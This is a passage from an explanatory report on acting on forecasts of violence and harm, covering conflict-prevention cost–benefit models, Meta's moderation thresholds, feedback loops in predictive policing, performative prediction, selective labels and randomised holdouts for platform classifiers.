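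The study's main limitation for the decision rule is that every story in it was already known to be misleading. The simulated platform never slows a true story, so the results give no information about F. The results also measure posts rather than harm, and halving the posts about a story may not halve the violence that follows. The model covers one platform, and the researchers expected it to fail for stories that the news media were also spreading. They didn't test it in the field, which would have required Twitter to change its rules for millions of people.

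Field evidence is still scarce. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (2024) also used simulations to study how delaying a label or sharing limit affects the users most likely to believe a false article. It again included only articles that fact-checkers had already rated false or misleading. Prosocial Design Network's research review, *What we know about reducing misinformation*, counts more than 250 papers on misinformation, but far fewer that test measures a platform could reasonably adopt, or that test anything outside a survey. Facebook's own staff produced its 2019 estimate for slowing long chains of shares, and the company didn't publish the effect on harmless posts. Nobody outside the platforms can therefore reliably estimate e or F for a circuit breaker.

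### The case for acting on weak forecasts

Economists who study civil war have made a serious case for acting even when most alarms are false. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses four million news articles and data on past violence to forecast outbreaks of armed conflict in about 190 countries a month ahead. Just after a conflict ends, the chance that violence resumes is close to 40% a month. After ten years of peace it is about 0.2%, the same as the base rate on the imaginary platform.

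Mueller and Rauh asked how high the risk must be before a policymaker should intervene. They assumed that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage, that a month of intervention costs $1 billion whether or not the forecast is right, and that an intervention works one time in four. The expected benefit is $25 billion multiplied by the risk, which exceeds the cost when the risk is above 4%. In their historical data, a threshold of 4.7% gave the lowest total cost.

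At that threshold, the policymaker would have intervened in about 25 countries a month. Only about 16% of the interventions would have come before an outbreak, or about five false alarms for every correct one. Even so, each intervention would have prevented $4 billion of damage on average, four times its cost. When Mueller and Rauh assumed that interventions work only one time in 20, the best threshold rose to about 20% and the number of interventions fell to about ten a month. The estimated savings between 2005 and 2020 fell from $13 trillion to $1 trillion.

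These savings depend heavily on the assumed damage. Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever a month with at least one death from armed conflict follows a month with none, yet they assume each outbreak does $100 billion of damage. For comparison, they cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's civil war reduced the country's output by $226 billion between 2011 and 2016, a figure that excludes humanitarian harm. If a typical outbreak did $10 billion of damage instead, the break-even risk would be 40% even for interventions that work one time in four.

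In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) also accounted for what happens after the first outbreak. Countries that have had one conflict often fall into another, so preventing the first may also prevent several later ones. They estimated that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence.

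The central scenario assumes that policies succeed in only 5% of cases, and the model allows for false alarms. It values a life at $900,000. Most of the remaining benefit comes from economic growth that war would have destroyed, so returns are much lower without the effect on growth. If policies also succeed in only 2% of cases and intervening during a war is very expensive, prevention pays for itself in only four of the model's 12 levels of risk. The success rates are assumptions, although the paper cites research suggesting that some interventions can reduce violence by almost half.

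The argument is persuasive for the policies these economists have in mind, such as creating jobs and strengthening public finances. The main cost of a false alarm is money, and part of that money still does some good, since a country that was never going to have a war can benefit from a jobs programme. There are exceptions. Mueller and colleagues found that cuts to public spending were followed by more conflict, and they cite evidence that some foreign investment in land increases violence.

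Humanitarian agencies use similar reasoning. The United Nations office that coordinates emergency aid (OCHA, 2022) described pilot projects that release money when a disaster forecast passes a set threshold. The projects covered only climate disasters and disease outbreaks, because conflict was still hard to predict.

Banning a march or limiting a political group is different because a false alarm takes away people's freedom to protest or organize and gives them nothing in return. The economists' model does not account for that loss. A weak forecast of unrest over bus fares may therefore justify reconsidering the fare or having ambulances ready without justifying restrictions on the people complaining.

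### Disputes over F and H

To use the decision rule, someone has to compare a lost chance to protest with injuries, deaths or damaged property. Economists can study how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which is where figures like $900,000 come from, but nobody has a comparable figure for a march that didn't take place. Some people would reject the comparison because they think a government may not trade political freedom for other benefits.

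Any threshold for acting implies a comparison between the harm prevented and the false alarms, even if no one states it. A platform that limits a group with a 3.5% risk is treating the prevented harm as worth at least 28 false alarms. Never acting on forecasts also implies a judgment, which is that preventing even a massacre is worth fewer than 28.

But the reply doesn't show that every action should be open to a calculation of costs and benefits. A society can decide that no forecast, however alarming, justifies banning a peaceful march, and still use forecasts to decide where to send ambulances. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, draw a related distinction between preventing speech in advance, which they regard as a form of censorship, and punishing it afterwards. Ruling out prevention means accepting some harm that an early ban might have stopped.

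A more practical problem is who sets the values. An interior minister may be the target of the protest, and may see a crowd that forces a resignation as a serious harm and a Saturday without a protest as no loss. Suppose an impartial official values the prevented harm at 10 times F, while the minister doubles the harm and halves F. The ratio rises to 40, and the break-even risk falls from 9% to 2.4%. On the imaginary platform, with the same classifier and evidence, this would justify acting against the groups with medium scores as well, raising the number of harmless groups affected from about 17 to about 121.

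Platforms have interests too. A company that fears regulation may exaggerate whichever error the current government dislikes more.

A platform has so many posts to check that it will block some legitimate ones and miss some harmful ones under any rule, so it has to choose which kind of error it prefers. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that platforms should make this choice openly because they cannot avoid it. Douek gives the example of Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. The company's automated systems obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements continued to appear.

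Douek's argument rests on two principles. Proportionality means that a restriction on speech needs a justification, and a more severe restriction needs a stronger one. Probability means accepting that a platform will apply its rules wrongly in some cases, and designing the rules with that in mind. Douek wants platforms to be much more candid about their error rates and their reasoning. Since most questions about online speech have no single right answer, she thinks public acceptance of the rules depends largely on how platforms make them.

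If the minister had to publish a threshold of 2.4% and the values behind it, opponents could challenge them, and a self-serving choice would be easier to detect. Publishing them wouldn't settle what a march is worth. Openness also works less well for forecasts, because Facebook can recheck the mask advertisements it blocked but can't check what a group would have done without the restriction.

### Meta's higher threshold

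In January 2025, Meta gave a rare public example of a large platform changing its thresholds. Its filters had been scanning for violations of any rule. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Zuckerberg said they would now focus on illegal and very serious content, and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. He said the filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything.

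This was a change to detection rather than forecasting, but it involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

Meta says that its enforcement mistakes fell. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimate that one or two in ten of its enforcement actions in December 2024 may have been wrong, when it was removing millions of items a day. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta then began publishing worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

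The fall in the number of mistakes is weak evidence that Meta's enforcement became more accurate. As Social Media Today pointed out, a platform that enforces its rules less will make fewer mistakes. If 150 of a platform's 1,000 removals are wrong, removing only 250 posts at the same error rate would cut its mistakes by 75% but leave its precision, the share of removals that are correct, at 85%. Meta did report removing less content in many areas. Its precision figures are more informative, but the estimate for December 2024 implies that 80–90% of actions were correct, so a figure of 91% could mean an improvement of anywhere from 1 to 11 percentage points.

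Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. It reported little change for most rules. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines figures from these reports and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
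| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers are trained and label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share of views roughly tripled, but the increase cannot all be attributed to the higher threshold. Reviewers changed how they labelled the samples, so some of the content they counted in late 2025 might not have counted a year earlier. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its 2026 reports. Wars and attacks produce more violent footage regardless of a platform's rules.

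Besides raising the threshold, Meta also switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, used additional signals in others, and added rounds of review. The reports don't compare the results with those for similar users under the old rules, so they can't show how much each change contributed. Still, Meta attributed the rise in violent content between April and June 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and then took further measures to limit it. That explanation is the best evidence in the reports that the higher threshold let more harmful content through, because Meta had little reason to invent it.

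None of the figures measure offline harm. A graphic video may distress viewers without causing violence, and a group planning an attack may post nothing graphic. So even the full set of reports gives no estimate of H, or of how much harm Meta's removals had been preventing.

In March 2026, Meta also moved its enforcement against "violence-inducing conspiracy networks" into its ordinary rules on violence and incitement. It now removes content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the content contains signs of a threat. This protects people who discuss either movement peacefully, but judging content item by item is part of why Facebook missed the danger of Stop the Steal.

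## How does acting on forecasts distort the data behind them?

Forecasting models learn from records that partly depend on where police or reviewers went in response to earlier forecasts. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, where it can form a loop. Officers go to a district because of a forecast and record offences there that nobody would have noticed otherwise, and the new records raise the next forecast for the same district.

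### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this loop in Oakland, California. They first estimated, without police data, how many people in each area used drugs. They did this by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's real demographics.

Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, as in the rest of Oakland. Estimated drug use, however, was spread much more evenly across the city and varied mainly with population density.

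Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This bias came from the original records. To simulate the feedback loop, they increased the crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

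The 20% is an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had given to police. PredPol also didn't forecast drug crime. Lum answered this last objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human-rights abuses. She explained that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because the health survey offered an independent check. She added that the loop would arise even if their estimates of drug use were wrong, as long as police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them. That is correct, but the strength of the loop then depends on how much extra crime they find, which the study didn't measure.

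### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to work out where the feedback loop leads in the long run. The model has two districts, A and B, one police officer, and an urn with a ball for every incident on record, red for A and black for B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour. A district's chance of being patrolled is therefore its share of the recorded incidents, and nobody discovers anything in the other district that day.

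The table shows one possible run. The record starts with one incident from each district, and the officer has a 50% chance of discovering an incident on any visit to either district.

| Day | Record (A–B) | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 50% | A | Incident |
| 2 | 2–1 | 67% | A | Nothing |
| 3 | 2–1 | 67% | A | Incident |
| 4 | 3–1 | 75% | B | Nothing |
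| 5 | 3–1 | 75% | A | Incident |
| 6 | 4–1 | 80% | | |

After five days, A has four times as many recorded incidents as B, although crime is equally common in both.

Ensign and colleagues show that when the districts have equal crime rates, A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value whose odds depend only on the starting record. If the record starts with one incident from each district, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, A's final share averages 60% and will nearly always be between 50% and 70%. On average, the loop preserves the original imbalance rather than making it worse, and further patrols never reveal that the districts have equal crime rates.

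Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. Suppose the officer discovers an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of them, but in the urn model B's share is certain to approach 100%.

This result describes the very long run, however. B's record grows only as A's record to the power of 1.1, so if both start equal and police keep every record, A's must grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before B gets 90% of patrols (ignoring chance). The loop is much faster if the crime rates differ more and the software discards old incidents, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day.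 The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Discovered and reported incidents

This version of the model includes only discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Reported incidents, which come from residents, depend much less on the forecast because a burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

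Residents' crime reports greatly weaken the feedback loop in the model. If discovered and reported incidents have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims rarely reported crimes got too few predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

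The British study *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of predicting crime hot spots, especially for offences that police discover through stop and search.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding discovered incidents more often in the district that gets more patrols. Suppose the officer visits district A on 90% of days and district B on the rest, and finds an incident on half the visits to each. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers 450 incidents in A and 50 in B. The police then discard 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 45 from each, so the record correctly shows equal crime. With this correction, the forecasts in a one-year simulation of PredPol fluctuated around the right split instead of drifting away from it.

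The correction discards most of the data, 410 of 500 incidents in this example. It also assumes that a visit to A is as thorough as a visit to B. If officers search more people on each visit to A, the corrected record will still exaggerate crime there. And if officers never patrol B, they make no discoveries there for the correction to keep.

### Evidence from real patrols

The main evidence against the claim that forecasts are biased comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Each day from November 2011 to January 2013, police in three divisions received a map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, had drawn the map, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests over 510 days. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly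 between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the target areas. Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm had chosen them, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

The trial could detect an immediate change in who gets arrested when an algorithm replaces an analyst. It couldn't show whether the arrests were fair, because any bias present on both algorithm days and analyst days cancels out of the comparison. It also left out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

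The trial was a poor test of the loop in particular, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same streets and crimes from both kinds of day entered the history behind later forecasts. The algorithm also predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report, so even the urn model implies only a weak loop. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" for software that uses arrests or offences over which police have more discretion. The Markup attributes the study to PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

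Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied PredPol's effects in a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the areas PredPol flagged for them. PredPol kept running the old settings in the background, so Jabri could compare places where police received the forecast with similar places where they would have received it under the old settings.

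Sending police to an area reduced serious property and violent crime there by about three crimes per 1,000 forecasts. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, but the evidence for this was weaker. Jabri also found that the patrols increased racial disparities in arrests, both for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents.

Whether patrols lead later forecasts to send police back to the same area therefore depends on the offence. Patrols deter some burglars, so police record fewer burglaries where they have been, and later forecasts may send them elsewhere. But patrols also find traffic offences that nobody would have reported, which adds to the area's recorded offences and may lead later forecasts to send police back. The Los Angeles and Oakland studies concern different offences, which may explain much of the apparent conflict between them.

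In a 2026 study, Semsar and colleagues tested whether older methods are any better. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and with hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were most frequent. Half of the eight scenarios included both reported and discovered crimes, and the rest included only discovered ones. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven scenarios and usually the fairest, but the researchers warn that its bias grew faster and might become worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, so a result from Oakland doesn't show which residents will get the extra policing in another city. The simulated patrols never deterred crime, so the simulation couldn't produce the opposite loop that Jabri's results suggest.

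### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change only the crime record, not crime itself. A forecast can also change what people do. A performative prediction changes the outcome or the data it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this concept to machine learning, but the idea itself is much older. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to the forecasts.

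A stable point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. If R(p) is the probability of harm after people act on a forecast of p, a forecast is stable when

R(p) = p

For a whole model, stability means that retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model again.

Suppose a march has a 40% risk of violence if police do nothing special, and they send enough officers to cut that risk by 6 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast. If the forecast is 40%, the extra officers reduce the real risk to 16%. Analysts who learn from such marches lower the next forecast to 16%, so police send fewer officers and the risk rises to about 30%. After several more rounds, the forecast settles at 25%, which is correct only for marches with that level of policing.

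When a forecast triggers action at a threshold, there may be no stable forecast, meaning one that remains correct after people act on it. Suppose a city bans any march with a forecast of at least 20%, and the risk of violence is 30% without a ban and 5% with one. Any forecast of 20% or more leads to a ban and a 5% risk, while any lower forecast leads to no ban and a 30% risk, so no forecast is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, explain that economists proved in the 1950s that a stable forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. A ban at 20% breaks that condition because the risk jumps at the threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

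Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing some forecasts at random. In the example, the city's analysts could forecast 19.9% for a random 60% of marches and 20.1% for the rest. Violence would then follow 20% of marches, almost exactly the average forecast, but the city would be banning 40% of marches at random. Perdomo shows more generally that predictions can pass demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

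### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Acting on a forecast can make the predicted outcome less likely (a self-defeating forecast) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a hospital predicts that a patient will soon need to return, extra care may prevent the return. If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict that a patient will die, the patient may die as a result.

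When a platform acts on a forecast that a post will go viral, it can make the forecast more or less likely to come true. If the recommendation team promotes a video because it is predicted to be popular, more people watch it. The safety team might respond to the same predicted number of views by slowing the spread of a rumour, so that fewer people see it.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can be correct at more than one level of risk. Suppose a police force forecasts no violence at a march, stays away, and nothing happens. If it had forecast a 50% risk and sent riot police, their presence might have led to violence half the time. Both forecasts are stable, meaning that each matches the outcomes it leads to, but the second leads to far more violence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a stable model produces data that give no reason to change it.

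The two effects can also offset each other in the data. The imaginary platform flags 517 groups, of which 18 would do harm if left alone. Suppose its action stops nine of these but angers members of the 499 harmless groups so much that ten of those groups turn violent. The platform then records harm from 19 flagged groups, or 3.7%, almost the same as the true precision of 3.5%. Its staff might conclude that the classifier is accurate and the action does nothing, when the action has prevented harm by nine groups and caused it in ten others. To find this out, the platform would have to compare these results with those for flagged groups it left alone.

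### When repression leads to more protest

Whether acting against a harmless movement can make it dangerous depends partly on how people respond to repression. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds no single pattern. Repression reduced protest in apartheid South Africa. Among far-right groups in Germany in the early 1990s, police intervention tended to escalate protest, but bans and trials reduced participation.

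The 2024 uprising in Bangladesh is an extreme case. Students first protested against quotas for government jobs. On 16 July police shot dead a 23-year-old student, Abu Sayeed, and a video of the killing spread quickly online. By 5 August the protests had become a national uprising and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, had fled the country.

Siddiqui and Roy compared the country's eight administrative divisions day by day to estimate a causal effect. Their method controls for lasting differences between divisions and for national events that affect all of them. More deaths in a division were followed by more protests there the next day. At the average effect they estimated, four deaths would lead to about three additional protest events the next day in a division that would otherwise have had nine.

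They then estimated the effect separately before and after 16 July. They found no significant effect of deaths on the next day's protests in the earlier period and a positive effect in the later one, and the difference between the periods was statistically significant. Siddiqui and Roy attribute the change to moral shock at the killings and the images of them. The dates fit this explanation, but the estimate for the earlier period is imprecise, and the model doesn't measure how many people saw the video or how they reacted.

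The causal interpretation also has a more basic problem, because the method can't account for local changes from one day to the next. If police expected a large march in one division tomorrow and used more force there today, deaths would come before the protest even if they didn't cause it. The death count also includes everyone killed in political violence, not only people killed by the state.

The study's machine-learning model explained about 65% of the variation in daily protests nationwide on days it hadn't seen in training. Recent use of excessive force against protesters was by far its most important input. But police can use force against protesters only where there is a protest, so this input may partly measure how widespread protest already was. It helps forecast protests, but its importance in the model doesn't show that force caused them.

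This study supports only the second half of a self-fulfilling forecast, in which harsh action leads to more protest. The first half, in which a forecast leads to the harsh action, is an inference here, because no AI forecast led to the killings in the study. More protest also isn't necessarily more violence, and the size of the effect can't be applied to platforms, because shooting demonstrators is far more severe than reducing a group's reach.

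### From districts to movements and viral stories

Closer watching produces more recorded violations, and this is the finding from policing research that carries over most directly to platforms. Suppose two online groups each contain 100 posts that break a rule. If reviewers read 80% of the posts in one group and 10% in the other, they will find about 80 violations in the first and 10 in the second. If the platform removes groups with more than 50 violations and treats removal as proof of danger, the next model will learn to flag groups like the first. Researchers have tested this kind of loop in simulations of policing, and Jabri's study supports parts of it in the field. It is reasonable to infer that the loop also operates when platforms watch movements, but its size there is unknown.

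Extra scrutiny may have distorted Facebook's data on Stop the Steal. Staff had reason to look harder at the movement's groups than at other civic groups, which could have widened the gap in recorded incitement between them. But scrutiny alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The feedback loop may be stronger when the real harm is rare. A platform has too few examples of riots to train a model on, so its developers may use rule violations instead. This replaces an outcome that newspapers would report with one that the platform's own reviewers find. EMBERS largely avoided the problem because analysts checked its warnings against newspaper reports of protests, which didn't depend on where the system had looked.

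User reports are the closest equivalent to a burglary victim's call to the police, so Meta's decision to wait for them before acting on lesser violations should weaken the feedback loop. However, members of a closed group who all support violence are unlikely to report one another, and opponents of a peaceful group can report it in large numbers. These possible problems are inferences, not measurements of how often reporting goes wrong.

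For Ensign and colleagues' correction to work here, reviewers must also sometimes look at groups the system hasn't flagged. Otherwise those groups, like a district with no patrols, yield no observations to reweight. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged groups would supply the missing evidence.

Police can return to the same streets for years, but a viral story may be over in days, before data about it can affect a new model. A feedback loop would therefore have to build up around a type of story, such as posts in one dialect or about one grievance. A peaceful tenants' campaign could then face more scrutiny because reviewers had looked closely at earlier campaigns.

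Groups can also rename themselves, change how they communicate, or form again after a removal, as Stop the Steal did. Siddiqui and Roy cite research on Belarus in the early 1990s, where strong groups responded to repression with less confrontational tactics. These cases show that movements can survive or adapt under pressure, but not whether groups change their behaviour to avoid a particular detection system.

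Fybish and Susnjak use the term "adversarial feedback loop" for cases in which people learn how a model classifies them and change the data it receives. If violent organisers stop using the words that trigger a flag, the system misses them, and the platform may wrongly record their groups as harmless. Peaceful groups may keep using those words because they see no reason to hide. A model trained on these records could become more likely to flag careless or innocent groups and less likely to flag dangerous ones that have learned to avoid detection.

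## How can errors be counted when the intervention may have prevented the harm?

Suppose the imaginary platform limits all 517 groups that it flags in March, and none of them causes serious harm. Supporters of the system can say that it stopped 18 dangerous groups, while critics can say that every flag was a false alarm. The records fit both accounts, because in either case they would show no serious harm from the flagged groups.

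If a group turns violent after the platform limits it, the outcome is also hard to interpret. The flag may have been right and the action too weak, or the action may have provoked the violence. The platform can count its errors directly only among the groups it left alone.

### Selective labels

When earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, researchers call the observed outcomes selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will come back for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. Judges release the defendants who seem safe, so those released aren't a random sample.

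D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If an officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the system was right. If the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. The errors the company could observe cost it money, while those it couldn't observe mostly hurt applicants who would have repaid.

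The platform has the same blind spot, because the errors hidden from it are its false alarms.

### Testing on past data

The easiest test is to run the classifier on old groups and compare its flags with what happened. This works well if nobody acted on those groups. If staff did act on some of them, the estimate of the classifier's precision can vary enormously depending on what those groups would have done otherwise. Suppose the classifier flags 517 past groups, and staff had limited 200 of them. None of those 200 turned violent, and five of the other 317 did. The classifier's precision is about 1% if all 200 were harmless, and about 40% if all 200 would have turned violent without the limits.

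Analysts can narrow that range by assuming that the groups staff limited would otherwise have behaved like similar groups that staff left alone. But staff may have acted on information that isn't in the records, such as a phone call from the police. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range rather than a single figure for such cases, where the decision-maker knew more than the algorithm.

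De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For instance, if staff always limit groups that mention petrol bombs, there is no similar unrestricted group to compare them with. The paper suggests using the experts' consistency instead. If several decision-makers keep rejecting the same kind of case, the analyst records the outcome as bad, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises the idea. This fills in the missing outcomes with the experts' opinion, so a prejudice they all share would enter the data as fact.

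The platform could use only groups from before it began to intervene, because their outcomes are complete. But those groups may be years old, and organisers may have changed their apps and vocabulary since then.

### Running the system silently

In a silent test, the classifier scores new groups but nobody sees the scores. The platform carries on as before and later checks which flagged groups caused harm. A one-month test would give a rough estimate of precision. If 18 of 517 flagged groups turned violent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.2% to 5.4%, which is narrow enough to show that a supplier's promise of 50% was wrong.

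Staff will still act on some of the same groups for their own reasons, and the platform can't see what those groups would have done otherwise. If there are only a few, it can leave them out of the count, as The Markup's journalists did with the predictions that Plainfield's police had followed up. But the groups that alarm staff most are also likely to be the most dangerous, so leaving them out would make the classifier look worse than it is.

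A silent test also can't measure how much harm an action would prevent, because it involves no action. And it tests the classifier on organisers who haven't yet had any reason to avoid it.

### A randomised holdout

The most direct way to measure both a classifier's precision and the effect of acting on its flags is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of flagged cases on which nobody acts. The platform might toss a coin for each flagged group and limit only the groups that come up heads. Since chance alone separates the two sets, they should contain about the same share of dangerous groups. The rate of harm in the holdout then estimates the classifier's precision, and the difference between that rate and the rate among the limited groups estimates how much harm the limits prevent.

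The holdout must be chosen at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that it isn't enough to study people who received a risk score and happened to go untreated. Similarly, groups that a reviewer on the platform cleared can't replace a holdout, because the reviewer cleared them for looking harmless.

A holdout test needs many groups. Suppose limiting a group halves its risk of causing serious harm, from 3.5% to 1.75%. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, the platform needs about 1,300 flagged groups in each arm. Reaching that number would take five months, with all flagged groups split evenly between the arms. About 45 groups in the holdout would go on to cause serious harm, and limiting the holdout groups would have stopped about 23 of them.

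The next table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker actions.

| Share of harm the action prevents | Groups in each arm | Months of flags | Dangerous groups left alone | Harms that acting would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | about 490 | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Half | about 1,300 | 5 | 45 | 23 |
| A third | about 3,300 | 13 | 114 | 38 |
| A fifth | about 9,800 | 38 | about 340 | 68 |

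Weak actions most need testing, but they also take by far the longest to test. Testing only the groups with the highest scores would require fewer groups but would not avoid the harm. About 28 flagged groups a month have a high or very high score, and ten of them are dangerous. Detecting a halving of their risk takes only about 95 groups in each arm, but about 34 of those held out would be dangerous. The test depends on harmful events, so it needs dozens of them however the platform chooses the groups.

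A smaller holdout, such as one flag in ten, would leave fewer dangerous groups alone in total, but it would take more than a year to produce a result.

### Is a holdout defensible?

The obvious objection is that the platform would deliberately leave alone 45 groups it had flagged as dangerous, and about 23 attacks would follow that it could have stopped. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who usually agree to take part and may benefit from the treatment, the victims of these attacks would not have consented.

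The holdout also spares about 1,255 harmless groups five months of false alarms. If one serious harm is 56 times as bad as one false alarm, the two effects cancel and the test does no net harm. At that ratio, the platform also can't tell whether it should be limiting groups at all. A holdout therefore does the least net harm when the case for acting is most doubtful. If a harm is thousands of times worse than a false alarm and the action is known to work, the platform should act on the flags and skip the test.

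Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that refusing to use a holdout is often the less ethical choice. Their example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, so that doctors can prescribe aspirin to women at high risk. If the aspirin works, these women have fewer complications, and a new score fitted to their records will underestimate the danger. A holdout limits the harm from inaccurate scores to the women in it, while the alternatives expose everyone to inaccurate scores. Under the paper's assumptions, the total cost of the holdout approach grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost.

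Doctors would still treat the women in that holdout, following what was best practice before the score existed. A platform could likewise exempt held-out groups from early limits but still enforce its rules on them. If a group posts a target's address, staff remove the post and call the police as usual. The test then measures what acting early adds to ordinary enforcement.

When a platform tests a mild action, such as a small reduction in reach, each dangerous group in the holdout loses little protection. But the table shows that the test needs so many groups that the total harm may be larger than in a test of a stronger action. A better reason to test mild actions is that people are usually unsure whether they work. The platform can also compare a mild action with a stronger one instead of with nothing, so that every flagged group gets some response.

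Defenders of holdouts reply that acting without a comparison is also an experiment, but an uninformative one. If the platform limited every flagged group for five months, it would restrict almost 2,500 harmless groups and still see about 45 flagged groups turn violent. It couldn't tell whether the action had halved a risk of 3.5% or had no effect on a risk of 1.75%. It might then restrict harmless groups for years without knowing whether this prevents violence. This reply is convincing for groups just above the threshold, where the evidence of danger is weak, but it doesn't justify choosing at random whether to restrict a group that has named a victim and a date.

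Randomisation can also create a loophole. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) warn in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that malicious users could exploit an experiment to post harmful content. If half of all groups were assigned to the holdout, an organiser who opened ten copies of a group could expect about five of them to be in it.

### Randomising the advice

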